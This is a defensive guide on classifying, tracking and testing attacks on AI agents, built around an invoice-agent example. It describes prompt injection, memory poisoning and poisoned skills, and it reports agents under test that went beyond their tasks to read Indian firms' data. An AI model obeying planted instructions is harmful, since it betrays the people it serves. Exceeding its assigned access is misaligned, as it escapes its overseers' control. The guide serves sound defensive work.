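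Memory poisoning qualifies as a new class more easily. Even the best email filter has nothing to find by the time the false note about delivery charges takes effect. A test that starts each attempt with an empty memory will also miss the attack. The company needs controls on what the agent saves and a test that runs over at least two sessions.

Truong-Le and colleagues put an attack in this class only if it could not work without the poisoned memory or reference data. If an email makes the agent send a payment immediately, and the agent also saves a note about it, the attack is ordinary prompt injection, although the team still has to delete the note.

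The rule works poorly for a company with almost no controls, because nearly every attack will get through and the company could end up with a class for each news report. It should compare new attacks with the controls a class ought to have, whether or not it has installed them. If early reports don't explain how an attack works, the team can file it provisionally under the closest class and decide once it can answer the fourth question.

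### Do new names inflate old problems?

Many supposedly new attacks on agents are old. Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988, and most of the malicious skills on ClawHub led to familiar malware. Companies dealt with stolen credentials, compromised suppliers and unwanted code execution long before agents existed. Researchers and security vendors also have a reason to coin new names for attacks, because a new name brings them attention.

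A board member of OWASP's AI security project said in its 2025 announcement that agents bring "a different class of threats into clear view". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners instead describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organisations to manage their security within established frameworks. MITRE has also moved in that direction. Its October 2026 release of ATT&CK, the general catalogue of attack techniques that many security teams rely on, added techniques focused on AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

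This is a good argument against a separate list of AI risks with its own staff and procedures. If one team assesses a supplier's software and another assesses the same supplier's MCP server, each may assume that the other has checked the tool descriptions. It's a weaker argument against adding a class to the company's existing list. The same guidance recommends using up-to-date taxonomies for agents, and names OWASP and ATLAS.

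An overly broad class can hide a missing control. Suppose the manufacturer's existing list has one entry for malicious outside software, with three working controls: signature checks, malware scans and fixed versions. The poisoned tax-number service could still pass all three, because its publisher signed it, its code is clean and its description was harmful from the first version. Anyone reading the list would see three working controls and no sign of a gap.

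Research on controls has the same problem. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of those links (42%) had been tested directly, and strong protection was uncommon. A safeguard listed next to a broad class may therefore never have been tested against the attack the company is worried about. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly criticises OWASP's lists for including too little about how attacks appear in practice and for being hard to turn into controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the example of the tax-number service supports the criticism.

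The objection is more persuasive about names than about classes. A company can record ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and later attacks like them as techniques, and add a class only when it can say which control or test was missing. Truong-Le and colleagues sorted 284 attacks into only eight classes, so a company with several dozen is probably treating techniques, or even flaws in single products, as classes.

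## How organisations track attacks and change their defences

A company can usually fix a disclosed flaw in ordinary software by installing the supplier's patch, but many attacks on agents have no patch. A poisoned skill, for example, may exploit only the permissions that the company gave its agent, so the company has to change its own settings and then check that the change works.

The work runs in a cycle:

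1. Collect reports of attacks.
2. Verify them.
3. Find the agents that the attack could affect.
4. Decide which agents to deal with first.
5. Apply a temporary restriction.
6. Reproduce the attack safely.
7. Change the control.
8. Retest the agent.
9. Record the result.

The order is flexible. If an agent can move money, the company may want to restrict the agent before anyone has finished verifying the report, because handling payments manually for a day costs little compared with a large fraudulent payment.

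### Why an inventory and action logs come first

Suppose the manufacturer's security lead reads that attackers are distributing malicious skills. She needs to know which of the company's agents load skills from outside. She can look this up in an agent inventory if it lists each agent's owner, model, tools, skills, stored memory, credentials and triggers, with version numbers where they exist.

Few companies seem to have an inventory of their agents. The New Indian Express' *AI can transform businesses, but beware of the pitfalls* reports that the consultancy Accenture found only a few Indian organisations kept a comprehensive inventory of their AI systems. Accenture sells security services, and its finding isn't specific to agents. But many of the agents in Arrakis's data had been idle for months, and people are unlikely to list an agent they have forgotten.

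Action logs show whether an attack worked in any of the places where the inventory shows one could. A useful log records what the agent read, which skills and memory entries it loaded, every tool call with its inputs, and who approved which actions. The agent also needs to be blocked from editing its own log, because an attacker could otherwise make it delete the evidence.

Detailed logs also create a risk, because a copy of everything the invoice agent reads is a second store of bank details. The company could instead log only an identifier and a hash for each email and leave the email in the mail system, as long as nobody deletes the email before the log expires.

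Organisations also have to keep logs long enough to check them for attacks that are disclosed later. Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft about five months before the public announcement. A customer that kept logs for 90 days would have lost those from the first two months of that period before it knew what to look for.

### Intrusions that Indian organisations did not notice

On 15 October 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, reported that AI agents under test had reached the live systems of several Indian organisations. According to the Indian Express article *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, the agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data. They got in with credentials and connection settings that organisations had left exposed, for example in public code repositories. None of the affected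 organisations detected the access, which the AI developers discovered in their own reviews and reported to CERT-In.

The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) and NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* also report that none of the organisations noticed the access. Business Standard's follow-up, *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls*, says that most were unaware of it, which is probably a loose paraphrase.

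The finding is evidence about monitoring and little else, because nobody had hijacked these agents and the Indian organisations were not running them. It also gives no detection rate. CERT-In learned of the cases from AI developers, so its count may leave out organisations that spotted an agent and blocked it. The Indian Express' *Rogue AI agents target Indian systems* notes that the sectors involved and how long the intrusions lasted are still unknown.

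One likely reason nobody noticed is that a login with a valid credential looks like normal use. Business Standard quotes a manager at the security company Acronis making this point, which applies to any company that gives credentials to agents. Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, adds that the agents reused the same exposed credential in separate operations. An alert on unusual use of that credential might have caught the second operation even if the first went unnoticed. The manufacturer could similarly set an alert for when a computer other than the invoice agent's server uses the agent's payment key.

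CERT-In also recommended keeping logs for at least 180 days, according to NDTV. Logs kept that long would have covered the whole period between the EchoLeak report and its publication.

### Where reports of attacks come from

No single source is fast, reliable and complete. The ratings in this table are general judgements, and individual reports vary a great deal.

| Source | Speed | Reliability | What it tends to miss |
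|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier notices | Often only after a fix | Good on which products have the flaw | Problems that the supplier considers the customer's responsibility |
| CVEs (public entries for flaws in specific products) | Days to months after discovery | Good on products and versions | Weaknesses that come from the design |
| Research | Often the fastest for new methods | Mixed, since tests may assume unusual access | How often attackers use the method |
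| Bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) | Fast for the supplier, slow for customers | Good once the supplier has reproduced the flaw | Anything still confidential |
| Incident reports | Weeks or months | Good on harm, often vague on method | Attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed |
| Sector sharing groups | Days to weeks | Depends on the original source | Attacks that members keep to themselves |
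| The organisation's own logs | Minutes, if someone is watching | Good on what the agent did | Events on a provider's servers |

Supplier notices can miss attacks on agents. Shaikh and Montaruli reported tool poisoning to four maintainers and vendors, and all four declined to treat it as a flaw in their own software. Customers who rely on notices from these suppliers may therefore never hear of a fix.

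Research can fill the gap, but it comes in bursts. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke AI agents in four ways within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's email and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical if the user had set the assistant to act without asking. A company therefore needs to know its own settings to judge how urgent the report is.

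Private reports reach customers more slowly. Customers learned of ZombieAgent only months after Radware reported it to OpenAI. The delay is reasonable, because publishing earlier would have helped attackers as well as customers. During those months, however, customers could defend themselves only with general restrictions. Suppliers may also struggle with the number of reports. *Appsec roundup* (Shostack, 2026) lists the strain that AI-found bugs are putting on Microsoft among the security news for November.

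Counting the entries in an AI incident database can overstate the number of attacks. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry called *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). The entry summarises an official warning and notes that no specific incident prompted it, but a simple count would include it. Many genuine entries also have nothing to do with attacks. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, cites an analysis of 169 public AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, in which 95% involved no attacker.

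Sharing groups save their members some of this reading. The 9 July issue of ADGM's *Weekly Summary Report* (2026), which Abu Dhabi's international financial centre prepared for financial companies, covered indirect prompt injection and malicious agent supply chains alongside phishing and ransomware. A bank's security team would therefore see the AI threats without following a separate AI bulletin.

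A small company could reasonably subscribe to one sector bulletin and to notices from every supplier in its inventory, and assign someone to check its own logs each day. It can wait to read most research papers until a supplier notice, the bulletin or MITRE covers them.

### MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw

MITRE is the best-documented example of an organisation turning reports into guidance. In an investigation dated 9 February 2026, it examined four recent cases involving OpenClaw (MITRE, 2026).

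| Date in 2026 | What researchers found or demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces were open to the internet, and an outsider could obtain credentials for connected applications through them |
| 26 January | A poisoned skill from the public registry could run code on the user's computer |
| 1 February | One click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the computer |
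| 3 February | A malicious web page could plant lasting instructions and let an attacker send the agent new commands |

MITRE lists a CVE only for the third case. A company that tracked only CVEs could easily have missed the poisoned skill, which worked because OpenClaw let skills act with the agent's full privileges.

The investigators broke each case into steps, matched the steps to ATLAS techniques and drew them as one graph. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) says the graph revealed "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on. The most common techniques were prompt injection, calls to the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. If several attacks have to change the configuration, a company can obstruct them all by making it read-only.

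That is a sensible way to choose controls, but four cases are too few to show which techniques attackers are most likely to use. All four came from security researchers, who look for striking new methods that a criminal with a working scam may never need.

MITRE also says it discovered seven new techniques unique to OpenClaw, but in the next sentence it says that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. By "new", MITRE may mean new to ATLAS. Either way, its statement does not establish that there are seven new classes of attack.

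MITRE listed the mitigation as still under investigation for three techniques, including escape from the agent's restricted environment and changes to its configuration. A company that has no tested mitigation can still switch off the affected feature or disconnect the agent.

MITRE's report came out two weeks after the poisoned-skill demonstration. By then, investigators had attributed more than a thousand malicious skills to the ClawHavoc campaign. That was fast for a reference work, but a company that relied on it alone would have learned of the problem too late. The report improved on earlier ones by connecting the attacks to possible controls.

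### Faster ATLAS releases

MITRE used to update ATLAS irregularly. Its list of updates has entries for 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, with gaps of up to seven months. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases. The Secure AI project, which was behind this change, also helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a faster format for analysing new incidents. Cunningham and Dotter don't name the report's subject, but it was probably the OpenClaw investigation.

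The project also helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations to ATLAS. The smaller number of mitigations does not necessarily mean that defences are falling behind, because one mitigation can apply to several techniques. However, a team reading the monthly release will often find a new attack listed without any new mitigations.

MITRE's general catalogue, ATT&CK, gets a new major version only twice a year (Sundar, 2026, *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*). NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), is also unsuited to following news. Its purpose is to give people a common language, and a draft of the 2026 edition came out in November. A company can check ATLAS every month for new attacks and use ATT&CK and the NIST taxonomy when it reviews how its lists are organised.

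### A poisoned skill, from report to retest

Suppose the manufacturer learns of the poisoned-skill demonstration. Its invoice agent reads invoices with a skill the company copied from a public registry a year ago. The security team needs a different kind of evidence at each point in the cycle.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Is the report worth pursuing? | A route that could plausibly reach one of the company's agents |
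| Is the attack real? | A second independent account, or a successful reproduction |
| Which agents are exposed? | The inventory, and a search for agents missing from it |
| Which comes first? | Each agent's permissions, and logs of the skills it loaded |
| Should the company restrict an agent now? | A plausible route to serious loss, even without full proof |
| Has the team reproduced the attack? | A harmless action that only the planted instruction could have caused |
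| Which control should change? | The point at which the attack would fail whatever the text says |
| Can the team close the case? | Failed attacks, a known reason for the failure, and normal work that still succeeds |

The team can verify the report fairly easily because MITRE describes the method and criminals used the same route in the ClawHavoc campaign. The researchers' skill reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but MITRE links this to weaknesses in the registry's interface that created false trust. The team should therefore not report the figure to management as 4,000 victims.

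The inventory lists the invoice agent. A search of company computers also finds OpenClaw, which a finance employee installed on a laptop to tidy spreadsheets. The laptop takes priority because OpenClaw can access the employee's mailbox and saved passwords and can install more skills, whereas the invoice skill is a fixed copy that a colleague has read line by line.

If the laptop's logs show that it loaded a skill from one of the known malicious accounts, the team has an incident and must disconnect the laptop, preserve the evidence and revoke the employee's credentials from another computer. If the logs show only harmless skills, the team can treat the laptop as exposed but probably not compromised. If there are no logs, the team has to assume that the laptop loaded a malicious skill.

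As a temporary restriction, the team suspends OpenClaw and blocks the registry on the company's network. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, similarly advises organisations to consider removing a system or adding compensating controls when they can't patch a flaw immediately. That advice is about attackers who use AI, but the same reasoning applies here. Someone then tries to install a harmless skill to confirm that the block works. The restriction also needs an owner and a review date, or it may stay in place for years or be lifted when an employee complains.

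The team can reproduce the attack without the original malicious skill by installing its own test skill on an isolated computer with no real credentials. The test skill contains a hidden instruction to create an empty file in a test folder. If the file appears, the agent has followed an instruction that the user never gave.

If the file does not appear, the model may not have followed the instruction that time. The team should repeat the test and also run the file-creating command directly, without the model. Running it directly shows whether the computer would allow the command if the model followed the instruction.

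The team can use MITRE's description of the weakness to choose the control. According to MITRE, outside skills run with the agent's full privileges and no sandbox, and they can write to the agent's persistent memory. A scanner that looks for suspicious sentences would leave those privileges in place. The manufacturer instead allows only skills from an internal store and runs them in a sandbox without credentials or network access. Finance can no longer install a new skill whenever it likes, so someone has to review requests reasonably quickly.

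The number of retests needed depends on the control. If the model's judgement is the only protection, an attack that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate of nearly 14%, at 95% confidence. If ordinary code blocks any skill that is not in the internal store, a few tests of each way to install a skill may be enough, because the result doesn't depend on the model.

The retest should also cover close variants, such as an approved skill that fetches further instructions from the internet or one that tries to save a note in the agent's memory. The invoice agent also has to process some ordinary invoices, because a change that stops the attack by breaking the agent will soon be undone.

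The team records the dates, the evidence, the decisions and who made them, the old and new settings, and the name of the test. Adding a permanent entry for the case to the company's risk or control library is a separate decision.

### When the provider makes the fix

Customers of a hosted service may be able to complete only part of this cycle. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so its customers had nothing to install. They could not examine the changed code or run the old and new versions side by side. If an attack stops working, a customer may not know whether the provider closed the route it used, blocked one phrase or updated the model for an unrelated reason.

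Customers hold some of the evidence themselves. The EchoLeak attack started with an email, so a customer could search its own mailboxes for similar messages even if Microsoft held the assistant's logs. Customers can also give the assistant access to fewer accounts and files, which helps regardless of what the provider has fixed.

The customer has to ask the provider for the rest. The provider should be able to say when it fixed the flaw, which attack route the fix closes, how far back it searched for misuse, and whether it would tell affected customers. If the provider says only "We have resolved the issue", the customer can record the flaw as fixed according to the provider, and keep its own restriction in place if the possible loss is large.

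A customer may be able to test the service by sending a harmless message to its own account, if the terms of service allow it. This can show that the fix has failed, but a pass is weak evidence that the fix works, since OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak would have passed such a test.

### Turning confirmed attacks into repeatable tests

A company can accidentally bring back a flaw it has fixed, for example by switching to a cheaper model, adding a tool or restoring an old configuration after a failure. A regression test repeats an earlier check after each change to see whether a known fault has returned. Every confirmed attack should become a regression test, because the team has already done the hard part of working out how the attack reaches the agent and what counts as success.

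For the poisoned skill, the test consists of the isolated computer, the harmless skill, the instruction to create a file and a check for that file. The company should judge success by what happened on the computer, not by the agent's reply. It can run the test whenever the model, instructions, tools, skills, memory or permissions change. Providers may also update a hosted model without the customer doing anything, so a weekly or monthly run makes sense.

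This kind of test is closely related to attack emulation, in which defenders safely carry out the steps of a known attack. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE's project has produced guidance and a structure for emulation playbooks, with code that lets users choose the model under test. The first scenarios covered prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. In May 2026 MITRE was still planning to release the code publicly and integrate it with Caldera, its emulation software. A company that wants to test payments, memory or exchanges between agents will probably have to write those tests itself.

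Ordinary cybersecurity has a good model for maintaining the tests. Atomic Red Team is an open library of small tests for techniques in ATT&CK. Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026) announced in March that the library's website now shows when each test last changed and which techniques have no test. A company could record the same information for its agent tests, plus the date and result of each test's last run.

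A long list of covered techniques can be misleading, however. A case study of 144 Windows detection rules in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* found that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques does not show how deep or good the detection is. Similarly, an organisation might mark "indirect prompt injection" as covered after one test with an instruction hidden in an email, without testing calendar invitations or supplier records.

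Regression tests replay old attacks to check whether known faults have returned. If a system passes, the fault has probably not come back, but a failure means that someone needs to act that day. Old attacks are a poor guide to new ones, however. Adaptive attackers have beaten defences that did well on fixed tests, so a company that only replays last year's attacks could become overconfident. It also needs people who try new attacks, and it can add whatever they find to its regression tests.

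### How to measure response time

Companies like to report a single response time, which can make it hard to see which step is slowest. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. Where that happens, a faster detector would save almost no time.

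Four measures would separate the main delays:

| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | The attacker first acts in the company's systems | Someone at the company recognises the attack |
| Exposure time | The company receives a report of a new attack | The team has a full list of exposed agents |
| Restriction time | The company receives the report or alert | A test confirms that the restriction works |
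| Repair time | The company receives the report or alert | The changed control passes its retest |

The difference matters in a case Tewari describes in the opinion article *Agentic AI*. Dave Kennedy, the founder of the security company TrustedSec, said on CNN that a group of AI agents had broken into a client's systems, stolen data and deployed ransomware in 14 minutes. The client noticed only when its systems went offline, about four and a half hours later. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed company, and the agents belonged to the attacker. If the account is accurate, cutting the client's restriction time from an hour to a minute would not have prevented the data theft. The client needed earlier detection, or limits that worked even if nobody noticed the attack.

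Average detection time leaves out attacks that nobody detects. The Indian organisations could have reported excellent averages while missing these intrusions completely. A company should therefore also report how many incidents it found itself and how many it learned about from outsiders. Legal deadlines can also miss undetected attacks. According to NDTV, Indian organisations must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, so the deadline never starts if they don't notice the incident.

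Organisations should measure repair time until a retest succeeds, not until someone closes the ticket. CERT-In's advisory also covered a separate, financially motivated campaign in which attackers used AI tools against Indian organisations. According to The Indian Express, victims that had only partly fixed the problem were attacked again within days, on a larger scale. If repair time were measured only to the first fix, a quick but incomplete repair would have looked like a good result.

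### What organisations have reported doing

There is much more advice on tracking attacks and updating defences than evidence that the advice works. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group CoSAI, is a framework for responding to AI incidents. CERT-In (2026) urges organisations to keep reassessing their exposure and validating their controls. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe the agency's plans to update its incident-response practices for attacks on AI. These are all recommendations or plans, and none shows that organisations that follow them stop more attacks.

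OpenClaw's maintainers based their threat model on ATLAS, and OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026) invites the community to report new threats and suggest mitigations. The draft is dated 4 February, five days before MITRE published its investigation. Tewari writes that after the Hugging Face incident, American banks limited what their internal agents could access, separated them from critical systems, restricted their credentials and built kill switches. He does not name the banks or report how well the changes worked.

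Even the use of ATLAS may be at an early stage. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks put it in the "Assess" category of its technology guide, which is for things worth exploring. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) says that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. This is one consultancy's experience, but it is consistent with the scarcity of published results.

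A company can gather some evidence of its own by running a drill. In the Business Standard article, Sunil Sharma of the security company Sophos advises organisations to test their incident response for a 2 a.m. scenario. The manufacturer could trigger a harmless alert from its invoice agent at that hour and measure how long staff take to suspend the payment tool. If the only person with permission to suspend it is asleep, the restriction time may be six hours even though everyone followed the procedure.

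## How agents make existing risks worse

The manufacturer assessed its risk of payment fraud when clerks entered every payment by hand. If it now lets the agent release routine payments by itself, a fraud would still send money to the wrong account, but the old assessment may badly underestimate how much. A team that looks only for new attacks could miss this, because payment fraud has been on the company's list of risks for years.

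An amplified risk is one that existed before agents and that agents make more likely, larger, faster or harder to detect. It is easy to confuse with three other situations.

| Term | What has changed | Example at the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified risk | The likelihood, size, speed or visibility of a known loss | The agent pays far more invoices, so a day of undetected fraud costs more |
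| New cause of an old risk | How the loss comes about | Hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment, as a forged letter might once have done |
| New risk | The kind of loss | The company has to discard the agent's notes because it can't tell which are false |
| Changed name | Only the label | An entry for "agent identity risk" covers the same unused passwords as an older entry |

Entirely new kinds of loss are hard to find, and even the discarded notes could count as ordinary data corruption. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator IMDA, describes an agent's components as new sources of risk but adds that "the risks themselves are familiar".

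A single attack can both introduce a new cause of an existing risk and amplify that risk. The company needs a control that addresses the new cause, such as reading tool descriptions before connecting a tool, but for the amplified risk it may only need to make an existing control faster or stricter.

### Six ways a risk grows

| What increases or weakens | Example | Control that may fall short |
|---|---|---|
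| More actions | The agent pays thousands of invoices a day | A daily check designed for a few payments |
| Faster action | Money leaves seconds after an email arrives | A supplier's complaint the next morning |
| Wider access | The agent can open contracts as well as invoices | Separate permissions for separate jobs |
| Longer persistence | A false note affects every later invoice from a supplier | Ending the session |
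| More connections | The agent gives tasks to another agent with its own credentials | A review of the first agent's permissions |
| Weaker visibility | The log shows a payment but not the text that prompted it | An investigation after the loss |

These effects can multiply. If an agent makes ten times as many payments and a fraud takes twice as long to detect, the company can lose twenty times as much.

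Researchers have shown in experiments that attacks on agents can persist and can spread from one agent to another, but the case that agents let attackers do harm in greater volume rests largely on scenarios. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026), from a company that sells threat intelligence, describes an attacker who hides instructions in customer messages and gets service agents to issue thousands of fraudulent refunds. In another scenario, a planted instruction makes agents split every support ticket into smaller ones until the ticketing system fails. Both scenarios are plausible but hypothetical, and they don't show how often such attacks happen.

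Visibility is also worse because people can't watch everything an agent does. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, and recommends human approval at significant checkpoints instead. IBM's *AI agents* (2025) says it can be hard to trace which component caused an action, or to reproduce an agent's behaviour after one of its tools has changed.

An agent can also reduce a risk, for example by matching every invoice to an order, including those a tired clerk would have approved without checking. IBM's *The evolving ethics and governance landscape of agentic AI* goes too far in claiming that agentic AI amplifies all the risks of earlier AI because people are less involved. A company that accepted this would mark every risk on its list as amplified, and the label would no longer help it decide which controls to re-examine first.

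### Where IBM and Recorded Future disagree

IBM maintains the AI Risk Atlas, a public list of AI risks. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Risk Atlas* that companies use the list as a shared vocabulary for deciding which risks apply to a project. IBM labels its agent entries as either specific to agentic AI or amplified by it. Recorded Future also separates existing risks that agents amplify from new ones they introduce. The two companies reach opposite conclusions about two of the main attacks in this field.

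| Risk | IBM | Recorded Future |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Amplified | New |
| Compromised tools and suppliers | New | Amplified |
| Misuse of an agent's access | Amplified | Amplified |
| Confidential data reaching users | Amplified | No separate label |
| Confidential data reaching other tools | New | No separate label |

They disagree because they compare agents with different things. IBM starts from the risks of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that agents run on. Planted instructions already affected those models, so IBM's *Exploit trust mismatch risk for AI* treats injection attacks as an existing risk that agents amplify. A model without tools has no tool supplier to compromise, which may explain why IBM's *Attack on AI agents’ external resources risk for AI* treats attacks on those resources as specific to agents.

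Recorded Future compares agents with a company's ordinary computer systems. Attackers have compromised software suppliers for years, but they can also take over an agent by sending it a persuasive email, which wouldn't work on an ordinary accounting program.

IBM also changes its baseline as the technology changes. In February 2025, its *AI risk atlas* listed prompt injection as a new risk specific to generative AI. By May, IBM was describing injection attacks as a risk that agents amplify. The two labels are consistent because each is relative to the previous technology, but a company that copied both into its own risk list would have trouble explaining them to an auditor.

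A company therefore needs to choose its own baseline, and the most useful one is the process the agent replaced. For the manufacturer, that means clerks who used ordinary accounting software and dealt with the same suppliers.

### Four familiar risks

**Data leakage.** IBM justifies both of its labels by saying that agents have several components and can take actions. But the manufacturer's employees could already email a contract to the wrong person or paste it into an outside service, so neither kind of leak is new to the company. The agent amplifies the risk if it can collect material from several systems in one request. A stranger's email that makes it do so, as in EchoLeak, is a new cause of leaks.

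Fraudsters sent clerks false bank details long before agents existed. Hidden instructions in an invoice are a new way to commit payment fraud, but they don't necessarily increase the risk. If an employee still calls the supplier before anyone changes its bank details, and the number of payments stays the same, the company may be no more exposed than before.

Some large frauds involving AI are not examples of agent risk. *The Infinite Surface* (Yee-Sobraques, 2026) recounts how an employee in Hong Kong wired $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with a deepfake of the chief financial officer. AI made the deception convincing, but a person made the payment, so an agent inventory and tighter tool permissions would not have helped.

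**Supplier compromise.** Recorded Future notes that groups linked to North Korea have planted malicious code in widely used open-source software. A coding agent may install the same code sooner and in more places, which amplifies the risk. In "slopsquatting", criminals publish malware under a package name that AI models tend to make up. Recorded Future also counts this as amplification, but it is better described as a new cause, since the attack exploits names that the models invented. Allowing developers and agents to install only approved packages would still stop it.

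**Excessive access.** IBM and Recorded Future agree that agents make this risk worse. Companies had forgotten accounts before they had agents, and a single idle agent with an old password poses much the same problem. The risk grows when a company adds thousands of agent identities to systems whose permissions it already struggles to manage. Agents may also use more of their access than people do. A finance director may never open most of the files her account can reach, but a hijacked agent using her delegated credentials could search them all.

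### When a working control is no longer enough

The effect of volume is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 5% of the manufacturer's payments go to the wrong account because of an attack, that each payment is $1,000, and that the company takes one day to detect the problem and stop it. The expected loss before detection is

exposure = payments per day × share corrupted × value per payment × days to detection

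| | Old volume | New volume |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a day | 20 | 2,000 |
| Corrupted payments a day | 1 | 100 |
| Exposure before detection | $1,000 | $100,000 |

The control in this example is a program that compares the day's payments with the supplier records every evening. At the new volume, it still runs on time and finds every corrupted payment. An auditor who tests whether it operates as designed will pass it, although the company now loses a hundred times as much before each check. The auditor also has to ask how much money can leave between checks and whether the company can afford to lose it.

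To bring the exposure back to $1,000, the company would have to detect the attack and stop the payments a hundred times faster, in about 14 minutes instead of a day. That assumes the agent pays invoices around the clock. If it makes all 2,000 payments in an eight-hour working day, the company has less than five minutes, the time the agent takes to make 20 payments.

Few finance teams could respond that quickly, so a limit that works before anyone notices the attack may be more realistic. Capping the agent at 20 payments a day would bring the possible loss back to its old level, but it would also remove the reason for using the agent. The company could instead cap only payments to new or recently changed accounts at 20 a day. A fraudster who needed a new account could then take at most $20,000, and the agent would still pay established suppliers on time. Holding every payment to a new or changed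 account until someone had called the supplier would reduce the loss further.

Manual checks can fail in a different way, when there are more items than staff can review. A clerk who needs one minute to check a payment could review 20 in 20 minutes, but 2,000 would take more than 33 hours. At that volume, the check no longer operates as designed, so an ordinary audit should find the problem.

Checking only a sample of payments makes the rise in exposure harder to see. If the clerk checks five payments a day, the chance of finding at least one corrupted payment is 25% at the old volume and about 23% at the new one. The control's reported detection rate would barely change, even though exposure had risen a hundredfold.

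The formula shows no amplification if 100 clerks were already making 20 payments each, because the company was exposed to the same $100,000 loss before it had an agent. But a fraudster would have had to deceive many of those clerks separately, whereas a single false note in the agent's memory can affect every payment it makes. If the agent works properly on 19 days out of 20 and sends every payment to the fraudster on the other, the average share of payments lost is still 5%, but the company loses $2 million in one day. A company should therefore estimate its losses on the worst day as well as on an average one.

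### Should AI be a separate risk category?

Yee-Sobraques, a risk executive, argues that AI is a force multiplier across every other risk category and "is not a risk category" itself. She criticises the World Economic Forum for ranking adverse AI outcomes alongside risks such as supply chain disruption. She thinks a separate category gives the false impression that a company can govern AI in isolation.

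She supports this with five cases, including the Hong Kong fraud and EchoLeak. The cases have no common entry point, and no single control would have stopped them all, so they are a good argument against relying on one "AI risk" entry with one set of controls. They are less helpful for deciding what to do about agents, because most of them did not involve an attack on an organisation's own agent. Her account of one case, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, does not mention AI.

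Yee-Sobraques also wants companies to use average time to containment as their main measure, arguing that "better taxonomies" cannot close the gap between fast attacks and slow governance. The payment example partly supports her, since faster containment reduces the loss. But a cap on payments to new accounts reduces the loss even if containment takes all day, and someone has to classify the risk well enough to know which payments to cap.

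The choice of category affects who does the work. If the manufacturer treats agents as a factor in every risk, the finance director remains responsible for payment fraud, whether a clerk or an agent makes the payment. She is well placed to respond because she can change the payment rules. However, the heads of finance, purchasing and IT may each assess the same agent separately, and nobody may notice that one compromised agent could cause a fraud, a data leak and a supplier dispute in the same week.

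A separate category for AI risk gives the board one person to ask and makes it easier to see how much the company depends on agents. But the head of AI may have no authority over payment procedures, and the finance director may assume that fraud by a hijacked agent is no longer her responsibility. A board member who adds the categories together will also count a loss twice if it appears under both payment fraud and AI risk.

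It seems better to record the loss once, under payment fraud, and mark the entry to show that an agent was involved. The finance director would then own the risk and its limits, while someone else keeps the inventory of agents and reports all the marked entries to the board together. This gives the board the overview that a separate category would provide, and responsibility stays with the people who can change the process. It depends on staff marking entries consistently, which they may not do if they can't tell whether an agent took part.

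The arrangement also leaves open who may switch the agent off. New Business advises companies to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. At the manufacturer, the finance director should be able to suspend payments without waiting for the head of AI to agree that the agent is at fault. At 2,000 payments a day, each hour of discussion would cost the company over $4,000 on average.

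## How risk and control libraries are extended

The payment fraud entry in the manufacturer's risk library is still based on clerks typing in every payment, so the finance director can't use it to tell whether the company's safeguards would stop an agent from making a fraudulent payment after reading hidden text in an invoice. Someone has to compare the attack with the entry, test the safeguards and record the result.

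Many organisations keep a risk library and a control library. A risk library is a maintained list of standard risk descriptions used in assessments. A control library is a maintained list of safeguards, each with an owner, a scope and a test of whether it works. With shared libraries, teams assessing different agents can describe the same loss in the same words and do not have to invent their own safeguards.

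### What an entry contains

Libraries differ in their details, but a company needs roughly these fields to decide what to do about an attack.

| Risk entry | Control entry |
|---|---|
| Permanent number and name | Permanent number and name |
| Cause | What the control does, and at what point |
| Consequence | Scope: the agents, tools and staff it applies to |
| Owner, who decides how much loss is acceptable | Owner, who keeps the control working |
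| Links to controls | Links to risks |
| Remaining risk | Test, and what counts as a pass |
| Review trigger | Evidence: the latest result, its date and the versions tested |

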